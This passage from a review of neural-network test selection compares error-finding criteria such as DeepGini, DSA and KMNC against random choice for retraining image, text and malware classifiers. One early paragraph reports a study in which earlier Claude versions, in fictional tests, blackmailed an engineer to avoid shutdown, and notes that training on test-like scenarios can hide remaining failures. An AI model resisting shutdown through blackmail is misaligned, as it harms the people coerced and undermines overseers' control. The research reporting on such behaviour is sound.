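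Retraining on an input can also teach the network something that applies only to inputs that hardly ever occur. Mindermann and colleagues point out that outliers often have high losses because the network has seen nothing similar. If similar inputs are also rare in use, learning the outliers does little to improve accuracy. For example, the network may learn the farm sign perfectly, and recognise every other sign by the same painter, without any measurable gain in accuracy.

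Training on failures can also improve scores on the test that exposed them without fixing the broader problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional test scenarios, earlier versions had sometimes behaved badly to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote many similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts that also showed good ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

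Measured by the test itself, this repaired the model almost completely. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma lowered the rate on the test just as far, with a twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the model's results on the audits.

The comparison with road signs is loose, because the team hopes for a much smaller step, from one snowy sign to another. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as one known trick for getting round a model's rules. For broad problems, they warn that direct training makes the remaining failures harder to detect, because the test no longer exposes them. The road-sign team would face the same risk if it measured improvement only on photographs like the ones it had chosen.

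### Whether the network loses anything

Retraining can make a network give wrong answers to inputs it used to get right, which researchers call forgetting. For example, the snowy 50 in the earlier table looks much like the snowy 80, so the network uses many of the same weights for both. Teaching it to answer "80" for the snowy 80 therefore makes it more likely to misread the snowy 50 as an 80.

Pruthi and colleagues call training examples that raise the loss on a given test image its "opponents". The opponents they inspected for a sample of handwritten digits tended to be images with similar pixels. The predictions most at risk from retraining are therefore probably those for inputs that resemble the chosen ones but belong to another class, and the damage could easily go undetected on a held-out set with few snowy 50s.

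Keeping the old training data during retraining (type II retraining) helps preserve performance on it. The network already fits most of those images, so their gradients are small at first. If an update on a new photograph worsens the prediction for an old one, the old one's loss and gradient increase, and the next time it appears in a batch, its gradient moves the weights back towards the correct answer. Type I retraining lacks this correction, which probably explains why it reduced performance on the original data so much in the large retraining study described earlier.

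Retraining on the old data as well won't preserve correct answers on inputs that data doesn't cover, though. If the original training set contained only summer photographs, the team would need to label some snowy 50s to keep the classifier reading them correctly. In the example, assuming that all the images are equally alike, one step on a snowy 50 would lower the loss on similar snowy 50s by 0.26 units for every 0.51 that a step on the snowy 80 raises it, so two snowy 50s would roughly cancel the damage from one snowy 80. A method that looks only for mispredictions would leave out those 50s because the classifier already reads them correctly.

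### Whether more mispredictions mean more improvement

Even if the first four steps held, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose that a classifier gets 10% of its photographs from Norway wrong. Errors on snow-covered signs (group A) make up 6% of the photographs, errors on signs against low sun (group B) 3%, and errors on a rare warning sign (group C) 1%. Retraining on ten labelled examples from a group fixes all its errors, retraining on fewer than ten fixes none, and nothing else changes. The team has money for 30 labels.

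The last column of the table uses a gentler assumption, that each label repairs a tenth of its group's errors, up to ten labels.

| The 30 labels | Mispredictions | Groups found | Gain, all or nothing | Gain, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from C | 100% | 1 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 10 from A, 10 from B, 10 correct | 67% | 2 | 9 points | 9 points |
| 10 from each group | 100% | 3 | 10 points | 10 points |
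| 1 from each group, 27 correct | 10% | 3 | 0 points | 1 point |
| 30 at random, on average | 10% | 1.7 | about 0 points | 1.4 points |

Retraining on thirty mispredictions from group C gains a ninth as much as retraining on twenty from groups A and B. The team could easily end up with such a set. If the network has never seen the rare warning sign, it may spread its probability over many classes, and an uncertainty score would then rank all these signs above the snow-covered ones. With gradual repair, even thirty randomly chosen photographs do better than the set from group C, although only three of them are mispredictions.

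Mispredictions are still useful for retraining in this example. The best set in the table consists entirely of them, and under the all-or-nothing assumption random choice gains almost nothing because it finds too few. The gain depends on which errors the team finds and how many come from each group.

Counting distinct faults instead of mispredictions solves only part of the problem. Selecting one photograph from each group finds all three faults, for a fault detection rate of 100%, but retraining on those photographs gains at most 1 point.

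Rankings designed to find errors can be redundant in this way. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* counts reading a 7 as a 1 as one fault type and reading a 7 as a 2 as another, which gives 90 possible types for ten digits. The paper's proposed ranking method covered fewer types than two surprise-based methods. Counting fault types requires no clustering, but it is a crude measure because different causes can produce the same type. For example, snow and glare can both make a model read an 80 as a 50.

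There is also some evidence that training sets weighted heavily towards uncertain inputs give worse results. *Robust Active Learning* compared 11 ways of choosing images, training networks on adversarial versions of the chosen images, and measured how far the entropy scores of each method's choices departed from those of the whole pool. On images of house numbers, the methods with the greatest departure tended to produce the least robust networks, with an average correlation of −0.65 over 18 rounds of selection. The methods also differ in other ways, so the departure may not be the cause, and the result concerns robust accuracy in networks built up from small training sets. Some of the same methods beat random choice on clean accuracy.

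Weiss and Tonella say that, for retraining, the aim shifts from finding inputs that the model gets wrong to finding inputs that its training data represented poorly. The two often overlap, but the model gets the ambiguous 4 wrong even though the training set may contain many similar inputs. Conversely, the training set may contain few images like a snowy 50 that the classifier reads correctly with a probability of 0.60.

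The inputs most worth labelling for retraining are scarce in the old training data and common in use. Choosing by scarcity alone would also favour the farm sign and group C. A team can estimate from its unlabelled pool how common an input will be, provided its test cars drive where the finished system will.

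## Experiments in which the two went together

Several studies have measured both how well a method finds errors and how much a network improves when retrained on the inputs the method picks. In most of them, the methods that were better at finding errors also produced better networks. The margins are often small, though, and the papers' tables contain exceptions that are missing from their summaries.

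### Early results on digits and taxiing aircraft

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, trained four digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a newer collection of handwriting on which they were less accurate. They ranked the test images in five ways. One used softmax entropy, and two used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 10 or 100 times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The other two used distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), computed on the last layer or the last two. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random order scores between 51 and 58, all five scored between 87 and 95.

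Byun and colleagues then added the top 600 images from each ranking to the 60,000 training images, retrained the networks, and compared them with networks retrained on 600 random images. The table gives accuracy on the EMNIST test set in percent.

| Network | Before | Random | Entropy | Dropout, 10 runs | Dropout, 100 runs | DSA, one layer | DSA, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74 | 97.48 | 97.95 | 98.09 | 98.06 | 98.18 | 98.44 |
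| B | 89.66 | 95.66 | 96.78 | 97.41 | 96.26 | 97.35 | 96.48 |
| C | 86.14 | 95.02 | 94.65 | 95.70 | 94.50 | 95.02 | 94.45 |
| D | 72.90 | 90.57 | 89.93 | 87.58 | 88.26 | 91.87 | 92.00 |

For the two strongest networks, every ranking beat random choice. For each of the two weaker ones, random choice beat three of the five rankings. Byun and colleagues suggest that a good network gains more from unusual cases and a poor one from ordinary ones. Differences in error rates may also explain part of the pattern. Network D got 27% of the test images wrong, so 600 random images already contained about 160 mispredictions, compared with about 26 for network A. A ranking has much less to add when random choice already finds many errors. But both versions of DSA beat random choice on D, so ranking does not always fail on weak networks.

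The study is also the earliest that lets us compare error-finding with retraining, and the methods that found errors faster mostly didn't improve the model more. For network A, entropy found errors fastest but gave the smallest gain from retraining of the five rankings, while DSA on two layers was slowest and gave the largest. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the methods in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and around 0 when the lists are unrelated. The rank correlation between error-finding and accuracy after retraining was −0.7 for A, −0.4 for B, −0.6 for C and 0.3 for D.

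Five methods are too few to draw firm conclusions from these numbers. Byun and colleagues retrained too few times for statistical tests, and they call the result preliminary. They don't say whether they removed the 600 images from the test set before measuring accuracy.

They ran the same test on two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position from simulated camera images, adding 400 images to each. Choosing the images at random raised the weaker network from 90.53% to 99.05%, and choosing them by the dropout rankings raised it to 99.56% and 99.71%. The stronger network reached about 99.9% either way.

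Feng and colleagues' DeepGini paper, which did more to spread the idea, reported that DeepGini beat the coverage and surprise criteria both at finding errors and at choosing retraining data. According to Weiss and Tonella, the paper did not compare DeepGini with random choice. The result therefore shows that DeepGini was a better guide than neuron coverage, but not that it was better than random choice, because coverage sometimes does worse than picking at random.

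### Gains over random choice in 100 networks

Weiss and Tonella filled that gap in the retraining half of their replication, using the split test sets described earlier and 100 networks per case study. For the harder test sets, each cell of the table gives the method's APFD, followed by its gain in accuracy over retraining on random inputs, in percentage points.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews |
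|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 87.8 / +0.89 | 72.4 / +1.30 | 68.9 / +0.57 | 68.9 / +0.37 |
| Maximum probability | 88.1 / +0.90 | 72.3 / +1.44 | 68.8 / +0.42 | 68.9 / +0.38 |
| DSA | 69.7 / +0.80 | 71.5 / +1.41 | 57.9 / +0.38 | 65.2 / +0.48 |
| LSA, per class | 65.1 / +0.11 | 64.3 / +0.78 | 47.3 / +0.23 | 56.1 / +0.20 |
| Neurons above their training range | 70.4 / +0.14 | 59.6 / +0.58 | 49.9 / +0.15 | 50.0 / +0.02 |
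| KMNC, two sections | 29.8 / −1.87 | 40.1 / −1.96 | 50.3 / −0.02 | 50.1 / −0.02 |

The best evidence that methods good at finding errors also choose useful retraining data is the rank correlation between APFD and gain. Across all the methods in the published tables (18, or 17 for colour photographs), it is 0.85 for digits, 0.87 for clothing, 0.65 for colour photographs and 0.87 for film reviews. A team that knew only which methods find errors well could have avoided the ones that make poor retraining sets.

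Much of that correlation comes from the gap between uncertainty scores, which did best, and coverage criteria, which did worst. It is less informative about methods that are close together. On digits, DSA and the criterion that counts neurons above their training range had almost the same APFD, but DSA gained 0.80 points over random choice and the coverage criterion only 0.14. DeepGini found errors much faster than DSA on digits but gained only 0.09 points more.

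Retraining on prioritised inputs improved accuracy only slightly more than retraining on randomly chosen ones. On the clothing images, random inputs raised accuracy from 72.17% to 75.20%, and DeepGini's choices raised it to 76.50%. Across the four case studies, random choice achieved between 62% and 76% of DeepGini's gain. On the ordinary test sets, no method in the table beat random choice by more than 0.29 percentage points. Weiss and Tonella conclude that most approaches perform very similarly for retraining and that chance during training strongly affects the result.

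They also say that DSA and a faster surprise measure "clearly" outperformed DeepGini on film reviews, even though DeepGini found the errors sooner. The four softmax scores rank these two-class inputs identically, so their gains should be equal, but they ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 points on the ordinary reviews and from 0.31 to 0.38 on the harder ones. Retraining alone can therefore produce differences of around 0.1 points, even after averaging over 100 networks. DSA's lead over DeepGini was 0.07 points on the ordinary reviews and 0.11 on the harder ones. The two surprise measures beat all four softmax scores on the harder reviews, so they may have a real but small advantage.

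### Combining uncertainty with diversity

*Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) introduced ATS, a method that builds a test set one input at a time. It gives priority to inputs with uncertain outputs whose pattern of probabilities differs from the patterns of those already chosen. If the set already has a photograph of a speed limit sign that leaves the network unsure between 50 and 80, a second one with similar probabilities adds little. In tests on four networks and four datasets, ATS beat neuron coverage methods both at finding faults and at improving the network.

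DeepGD, which searches for sets of images that are both uncertain and varied in appearance, did best at both finding faults and improving the model in a later comparison that included ATS. The table shows results from the experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues described earlier, in which each method chose 300 images. The first number in each cell is the fault detection rate in percent, and the second is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on altered copies of the test images after retraining on the same 300.

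| Network and data | Maximum probability | DeepGini | ATS | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, Cifar-10 | 54 / 5.35 | 53 / 5.12 | 50 / 4.62 | 57 / 6.85 |
| ResNet20, Cifar-10 | 56 / 4.12 | 58 / 3.45 | 52 / 5.97 | 59 / 6.18 |
| LeNet1, digits | 53 / 13.18 | 44 / 13.24 | 53 / 13.19 | 54 / 14.76 |
| LeNet5, digits | 63 / 13.02 | 59 / 12.92 | 62 / 13.08 | 64 / 15.82 |
| LeNet4, clothing | 51 / 7.33 | 47 / 7.41 | 49 / 7.62 | 53 / 7.69 |
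| LeNet5, house numbers | 58 / 0.61 | 61 / 0.54 | 58 / 0.63 | 62 / 1.26 |

DeepGD has the highest fault detection rate and the largest gain in every row, but without it the two measures no longer agree. Among the other three methods, the one with the highest fault detection rate gave the largest gain for only one of the six pairs, the 12-layer network. It gave the smallest gain for ResNet20, the clothing dataset and the house-number dataset. With LeNet1, DeepGini's fault detection rate was nine points below those of the other two methods, but its gain was no smaller.

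So something other than the number of faults probably explains DeepGD's gains, and diversity is the obvious candidate. DeepGD's sets had the highest geometric diversity in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and budget. ATS came second in 12 of them and DeepGini last in 11. ATS never found more faults than maximum probability in the table, but it gave a larger gain in five of the six rows, three of them by less than a tenth of a point. The average gains over the six rows were 7.1 points for DeepGini, 7.3 for maximum probability, 7.5 for ATS and 8.8 for DeepGD.

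This evidence is suggestive at best, given the leak and the missing random baseline described earlier. The paper also gives the number of mispredictions in each set only in its online materials. DeepGD's extra gain could come from more mispredictions, from more varied ones, or from varied images that the network already classified correctly.

### Generating images instead of choosing them

*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) separates errors from diversity more directly, although it generates test images rather than selecting them from a pool. Its method, SUNTest, looks for "suspicious" neurons, whose activity is associated with wrong answers on the training data. It then alters 200 starting images over several rounds, by changing pixels or by operations such as rotation. It keeps an altered image for further changes if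 it scores higher on a combination of how strongly it drives the suspicious neurons and how different it is from the others.

Guo and colleagues tested SUNTest and three older generators on eight networks, retraining each network on its original data plus the generated images. They then measured accuracy on test images mixed with adversarial examples in five proportions. As before, a kind of error is a pair of correct and predicted classes. The table shows averages over the eight networks and six ways of picking the starting images.

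| Generator | Mispredicted images | Kinds of error | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNTest | 771 | 167 | 13.1 |
| DLFuzz | 671 | 138 | 11.6 |
| RobOT | 654 | 86 | 9.8 |
| ADAPT | 461 | 107 | 8.7 |

The generators rank in the same order by mispredictions and by gain, as Guo and colleagues point out. The order by kinds of error differs slightly, since ADAPT exposed more kinds than RobOT but gave a smaller gain. SUNTest's advantage of up to 8 points is over ADAPT on one Cifar-10 network (12.15 against 4.11). Its average advantage over DLFuzz is 1.5 points. On both digit networks, SUNTest found more errors and more kinds of error than DLFuzz, but DLFuzz gave the larger gain (18.90 against 16.21 on one of them).

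SUNTest's gains also depend on the share of adversarial examples in the evaluation set. For one network trained on a 100-class dataset, SUNTest gained 1.66 points and DLFuzz 4.48 when a fifth of the evaluation images were adversarial. When all of them were, SUNTest gained 22.03 points and DLFuzz 18.60. In this case, DLFuzz would have been the better choice for a team that expects ordinary road signs.

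Different generators produce different kinds of image, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of the errors. Guo and colleagues' results also include a better test. They ran DLFuzz with starting images chosen at random, and again with starting images that DeepGini ranked as most uncertain. The generator, the number of starting images and the retraining were the same. Averaged over the eight networks, random starting images led to 593 mispredictions and a gain of 11.7 points, while DeepGini's led to 944 mispredictions and a gain of 11.3. DeepGini's images also led to more kinds of error, 156 against 123. For seven of the eight networks, the extra errors came with a slightly smaller gain.

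A plausible reason is that a tiny change is enough to make the network misclassify an uncertain image. If DLFuzz lowers the probability of the correct label for an 80 sign from 0.51 to 0.49, and the network now misreads the sign, the misprediction count goes up by one. But the loss on the image hardly changes, so the network has little more to learn from it than before. This would make the error count a poor measure whenever many of the errors are only just wrong.

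The study also tested SUNTest with parts switched off. The average gain was 13.06 points with both measures, 12.78 with only the measure that seeks errors, and 12.74 with only the measure that seeks diversity. The errors-only version exposed more errors or more kinds of error than the diversity-only version in 11 of 16 comparisons, but its gain was practically the same. Replacing the suspicious neurons with random ones lowered the gain more, to 11.45.

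### Adversarial images and criteria from inside the network

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a way to rank test inputs when the tester can see only a network's answers. The method trains a small stand-in network to copy those answers, makes many slightly damaged versions of the stand-in, and gives priority to adversarial images on which the damaged versions' answers differ from the stand-in's. The paper reports that it finds more errors than the methods it was compared with and chooses better inputs for retraining.

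The error counts can't support that comparison. On digits, the networks misclassified about 40% of the adversarial images, and the fault detection rate for random choice averaged 0.89. A random set can contain 89% of all the errors only if it covers about 89% of the pool. Any other set of that size would leave out only about 11% of the images, so it could miss at most about a quarter of the errors, but one method with the same budget missed two-thirds of them. Two of the printed rates are also above 1, which the formula doesn't allow.

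The retraining results don't have this problem. The table averages the change in accuracy on held-out adversarial images over all 24 settings.

| Method | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +13.9 |
| Random choice | +11.7 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | +11.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +10.8 |
| Kernel density estimation | +9.5 |
| The paper's own method | +8.8 |
| Softmax scores (DeepGini and two others) | +1.6 to +5.6 |
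| DSA | +0.8 |

The paper observes that criteria based on activations, such as neuron coverage and kernel density estimation (a relative of LSA), gave better retraining gains than the softmax scores did. On average, this holds except for DSA, which also uses activations but came last. Only neuron coverage had a better average than random choice. The proposed method beat random choice in 16 of the 24 settings but failed badly in three. On one digit network, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points, while random choice raised it by 14 to 19.

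The networks were apparently retrained on the chosen images alone (type I retraining), which may explain some of the losses. The result is also the opposite of what Weiss and Tonella found, since neuron coverage often did worse than random selection in their tests. This study used adversarial images, while theirs used mostly natural or corrupted ones.

### Comparing methods instead of errors

Nearly all of these experiments compare whole methods. DeepGini and neuron coverage differ in how many errors they find, but also in which classes they favour, how varied their selected inputs are and how close those inputs lie to the boundary between classes. If the inputs DeepGini selects produce a better network, any of these differences could be the reason.

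A direct test would vary only the number of mispredictions and hold everything else constant. On a labelled benchmark, a researcher could build sets of 200 photographs containing 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mispredictions, drawing both the mispredicted and the correctly predicted photographs at random from the pool. Retraining on each set and measuring accuracy on the same held-out photographs would show how much additional errors improve accuracy and whether the benefit levels off. Repeating this with errors from many clusters, and then from only a few, would separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their diversity.

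Guo and colleagues' two sets of starting images for DLFuzz come closest to such a test, and the additional errors brought no additional gain. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, whose method did best on both measures, say they still need to study how fault detection relates to a method's ability to repair the model.

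## A 2026 comparison in which the two came apart

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how well 15 selection criteria work for finding errors and for retraining, on images, text and Android apps. They reported that, for classifiers, the criterion that exposed the most mispredictions gave the worst retraining result. Parts of that finding don't hold up when checked, but a weaker version does.

### Thirty settings

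Zhang and colleagues tested 13 networks: three that read handwritten digits, four that predict steering angles, two that sort Android apps into harmless and malicious, and four that judge film reviews. Each network first faced ordinary test data, which gives 13 settings. Another 17 settings used pools in which half the inputs came from shifted data of one of five kinds:

- corrupted, as in Weiss and Tonella's harder test sets
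- adversarial
- natural, meaning data of the same kind from another source, such as product reviews instead of film reviews
- label shift, in which the classes occur in unusual proportions (34% of the digits are zeros, for example)
- temporal, with apps from 2018 and 2019 given to a network trained on apps from 2017.

Zhang and colleagues used each criterion to choose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs from each pool, or 125 on average. They counted the mispredictions and the clusters they fell into, retrained the network on the chosen inputs and recorded the change in accuracy. They also measured how well the network's accuracy could be estimated from each set. Five of the criteria need class probabilities or predicted classes, so they can't rank steering images and have results for only 22 of the 30 settings. The other ten have results for all 30.

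### Errors found and accuracy gained

The table covers the 22 classification settings. Zhang and colleagues report some of these averages directly. The rest, including those for random choice and basic neuron coverage, were calculated by removing the steering results from the paper's averages over all 30 settings.

| Criterion | Mispredictions in an average set of 125 | Gain in accuracy (points) |
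|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) | 105.1 | −0.28 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 3.59 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 3.69 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 4.31 |
| Random choice | 15.6 | about 4.3 |
| K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | 13.5 | 4.37 |
| PACE | 13.1 | 4.15 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 8.6 | about 4.3 |

PACE, which was designed to estimate accuracy, groups the pool into clusters and picks representative inputs from each. DSA ranked first at finding mispredictions in 21 of the 22 settings. It also covered the most fault clusters, 10.2 on average against about 7 for DeepGini and entropy, so the link between finding errors and improving the network fails even when distinct faults are counted.

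Two criteria were designed specifically for choosing retraining data. MCP gained 2.85 points and DAT 4.01, and neither led.

Zhang and colleagues name KMNC, geometric diversity and PACE as the best three methods for retraining classifiers, but don't mention that random choice did about as well as any of them. KMNC beat random choice by less than a tenth of a point. In every setting of one dataset, KMNC took over an hour on average to pick 200 inputs, while random choice took a fraction of a second. In the study's significance tests for retraining, KMNC was in the top group in only two of the 22 settings, geometric diversity in one and PACE in eight.

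The network often mattered more than the criterion. On ordinary film reviews, one network lost 1.0 to 3.2 points and another gained 2.7 to 4.9 points, whichever of the 15 criteria was used to select their data.

### The average row in the published tables

The averages in the last row of the published tables are not directly comparable, because each criterion is averaged over every setting where it could run. DeepGini's 3.59 covers 22 settings, while random choice's 4.04 covers 30. On the same 22 settings, random choice gained about 4.3, which widens its lead over DeepGini from 0.45 to about 0.7 points.

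The row also changes the order of the leaders. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy ranks first with 4.46 and PACE second with 4.44, both ahead of KMNC with 4.29, because they did well on steering images. Almost all of that advantage comes from one setting, the half-adversarial steering images, where PACE gained 40.7 points, compared with an average of 0.2 on the other seven steering settings.

Mispredictions are also harder to compare across the row because the steering counts are averages over 11 error thresholds. Random choice has 21.6 mispredictions in the row but 15.6 on classification alone.

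### What changes with the budget

As the budget grew, the ranking for error-finding hardly changed, but the ranking for retraining changed a great deal. DSA was the best at finding errors at every budget, with DeepGini and entropy next. For retraining, the diversity criterion based on the standard deviation of the inputs' features climbed from last place to first, and its average gain rose from 0.89 points with 50 labels to 4.76 with 200. Geometric diversity also climbed, while the uncertainty scores and neuron coverage fell.

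A set of 50 inputs chosen to be unlike one another probably contains many unusual ones, and a larger set begins to cover the pool. Zhang and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

They also ran one film-review network with budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels.

| Criterion | Budgets of 50–200: mispredictions / gain | Budgets of 500–1,000: mispredictions / gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 / −0.95 | 109 / +4.50 |
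| DeepGini | 63 / −1.26 | 356 / +3.42 |
| KMNC | 20 / −1.34 | 96 / −0.18 |
| DSA | 119 / −2.85 | 610 / −3.43 |

With the larger budgets, random choice and DeepGini both went from a loss to a clear gain. DSA did not, although about 80% of the inputs it selected were mispredictions. KMNC, the overall leader for small budgets, gained nothing here. Geometric diversity gained the most, at 4.90 points. These results come from one network on one dataset, so they are better evidence of how unstable the rankings are than of which criterion to use.

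### The malware settings

DSA's average gain of −0.28 points depends heavily on the Android apps. It lost 23.3 points on the pool that included apps from 2018 and 27.9 on the one that included apps from 2019. Without the seven app settings, its average gain over the remaining 15 is 3.6 points, still below DeepGini's 4.4 and KMNC's 5.2 on the same settings.

The main results for apps must come from type I retraining, which uses the chosen inputs alone, because their averages match the type I figures in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two types. On the 2019 pool, the main results average about −2.2 points across the criteria, and the comparison gave −2.2 for type I and −3.5 for type II. So the network that lost 27.9 points had been trained on a few dozen to 200 apps and no other data.

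The network had misclassified every one of those apps. In a task with two classes, the correct label for a misclassified app is always the class the network did not choose. If the network is retrained only on such apps, every example therefore teaches it to reverse its answer, and there are no correctly classified apps to counteract this. If it was right 96% of the time beforehand, reversing its answers greatly reduces its accuracy.

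This can't be the whole explanation. On the pool with altered class proportions, 117.5 of DSA's 125 apps were mispredictions, yet the loss was only 5.3 points. The standard-deviation criterion lost 14.2 points on the 2018 pool and 13.9 on the 2019 pool, although only about four of its 125 apps were mispredictions. An unusual set of apps was apparently enough to harm the network without mispredictions. It isn't clear that keeping the old data would have prevented this, since the average result under type II was worse. The large malware losses are therefore poor evidence of how mispredictions affect a network.

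DSA also did badly on film reviews, where Zhang and colleagues kept the old training data. On the four ordinary settings, it lost 1.5 points on average, while random selection gained 0.9.

### Why DSA found so many errors

DSA's score for error-finding conflicts with other studies. In all eight of Weiss and Tonella's test sets, DSA ranked errors less well than DeepGini. In the DeepGD experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that DSA revealed fewer distinct faults than DeepGini in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. With 300 labels on one Cifar-10 network, for example, its fault detection rate was 45% against 58%. (Li and colleagues got near-random results from DSA, but they turned the scores into coverage first, so their test has little bearing on this one.)

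*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps check whether DSA is weak over a whole ranking but excellent at the very top, where Zhang and colleagues looked. It compared 12 existing methods, including random choice, on 14 pairs of dataset and network. One of its measures covers only the first 500 inputs in each ranking, and divides the area under the curve of errors found by the area for a perfect ranking. A method whose first 500 inputs are half errors, spread evenly, scores about 0.5. DSA scored slightly below DeepGini on all 14 pairs. On film reviews, DSA scored 0.49 and 0.51, and DeepGini scored 0.50 and 0.52.

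DeepGini's results agree across the two studies. About half of the reviews it chose were mispredictions in Zhang and colleagues' tests too, as one would expect when a two-class network gives both classes a probability near 0.5. DSA's results differ. On ordinary reviews, 96% of its choices were mispredictions, so reversing the network's answer on the reviews it chose would have been right 96% of the time.

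Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to its sensitivity to the boundary between classes. But DeepGini also ranks inputs near that boundary highly, and a two-class network should be wrong on such inputs about half the time rather than almost always.

*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) warns that the results can depend very heavily on which layer's activations a tester uses. DSA might gain information that the output probabilities lack, but only with a remarkably good choice of layer.

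Another possibility is that the program used the wrong class as the input's own. The original definition, from *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), uses the class that the network predicts. A malicious app that the network classifies as harmless probably has activations close to those of harmless apps and far from those of the malicious apps in the training set. If the program used the correct class by mistake, the app's DSA would be very high because the network was wrong, and mispredictions would fill the top of the ranking. No team could use such a score, since it requires the labels that the team is trying to avoid collecting.

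Nothing in the published description shows that this happened, and one result counts against it. On ordinary digits with the weakest network, DSA found 45 mispredictions and DeepGini found 69, but a score that used the correct labels should have done better. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, their advice to always choose the most surprising inputs when testing classifiers depends on a result that three other comparisons contradict.

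How DSA found its errors matters less for retraining. The sets it selected were mostly mispredictions, and they weren't good training data in this study. Weiss and Tonella, who selected a much larger share of each test set, found no significant difference between DSA and the softmax scores for retraining.

### The result without DSA

DeepGini gives a cleaner test because its error counts agree with those in other work. In at least 16 of the 22 classification settings, the network improved less with DeepGini's inputs than with random ones. KMNC found fewer than a quarter as many mispredictions as DeepGini, but its inputs improved the network more in 21 of the settings.

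The contrast is sharpest on the digits, where DeepGini found 10 to 51 times as many mispredictions as random choice in the three ordinary settings but improved accuracy less each time. Zhang and colleagues test on the rest of the pool, though, which puts methods that find many errors at a disadvantage. To allow for this, the last number in each cell below is the net fall in errors as a share of the errors left in the pool, assuming that accuracy was measured on that remainder both before and after retraining.

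| Network (errors on 10,000 digits) | Random choice: found / gain / share corrected | DeepGini: found / gain / share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (514) | 6.75 / 3.94 / 77% | 68.75 / 3.41 / 76% |
| LeNet-4 (321) | 4.5 / 2.60 / 81% | 62.25 / 2.04 / 78% |
| LeNet-5 (132) | 1.0 / 0.96 / 72% | 51.25 / 0.45 / 55% |

For the two weaker networks, DeepGini's disadvantage nearly disappears. For LeNet-5, DeepGini could not have matched the 0.96 points gained by random choice. It left about 81 errors among some 9,875 digits, so correcting all of them would have gained only 0.82 points. The remaining difference in the share of errors corrected may reflect which errors were left, since DeepGini tends to miss errors that the network makes with high confidence, and these may be harder to fix.

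In the digit results, training on ten or more times as many mispredictions as random choice supplied brought no visible benefit. This doesn't show that mispredictions are worse to train on than random images. It is also limited evidence against selecting them, because the chosen images can't have contributed much to the gains. Random choice added only about 125 digits, about seven of them mispredicted, to 60,000 old ones, yet retraining removed three-quarters of the LeNet-1 network's errors. More passes over the old data must account for most of this. All 15 criteria produced gains between 3.39 and 4.12 points for that network.

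The half-adversarial digits show the same problem on a larger scale. The network got half of this pool wrong, and nearly all of its errors were on attacked images. Basic neuron coverage picked sets with fewer than two mispredictions on average, so almost all of its choices must have been ordinary digits. Retraining on them together with the old data still raised accuracy by about 37 points. DeepGini's sets contained 118 mispredictions and raised accuracy by 33 points, while random sets contained 61 and raised it by 38.

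Many of the old attacks probably stopped working because further training changed the weights, regardless of which images the team added. This one setting accounts for 1.7 points of KMNC's average gain of 4.37. Over the other 21 settings, KMNC averages a gain of 2.8 points and DeepGini 2.2, and neither figure is much evidence of how well the network would resist new attacks.

On the half-adversarial pool of steering images, several criteria happened to select sets with almost the same number of mispredictions, but those sets improved the model by very different amounts.

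| Criterion | Mispredictions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 58.8 | 40.7 |
| Standard deviation | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| Likelihood-based surprise adequacy | 53.9 | 39.5 |
| Geometric diversity | 54.7 | 29.4 |
| EST | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| DR | 53.6 | 4.1 |

(EST and DR were both designed for estimating accuracy.) Basic neuron coverage found 122 mispredictions, more than twice as many as any of these, and gained 35.8. The number of errors found clearly didn't determine the gain. The choice of images may have, but chance in retraining could also produce differences this large on a fixed set of attacks, and Zhang and colleagues ran the likelihood-based criterion and DR only once.

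Film reviews give the fairest comparison, because their pools are so large that removing a hundred errors barely changes them. On average across the four ordinary settings, random sets had 20 mispredictions and gained 0.9 points, DeepGini's had 64 and gained 0.5, and DSA's had 121 and lost 1.5. With half-adversarial reviews, DeepGini gained more than random choice, 8.2 points against 7.5. DeepGini's extra errors therefore made little difference, while the sets that were almost all errors did worse than both.

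This disagrees with Weiss and Tonella's tests, in which DeepGini's choices beat random ones on all eight test sets, though never by more than 1.30 points. Their design is more reliable on this question because it used 100 networks and the same held-out data for every method. Both studies are compatible with a small benefit from uncertain inputs, provided the team chooses enough of them. Neither supports the idea that the gain grows in proportion to the number of errors.

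### Another 2026 study

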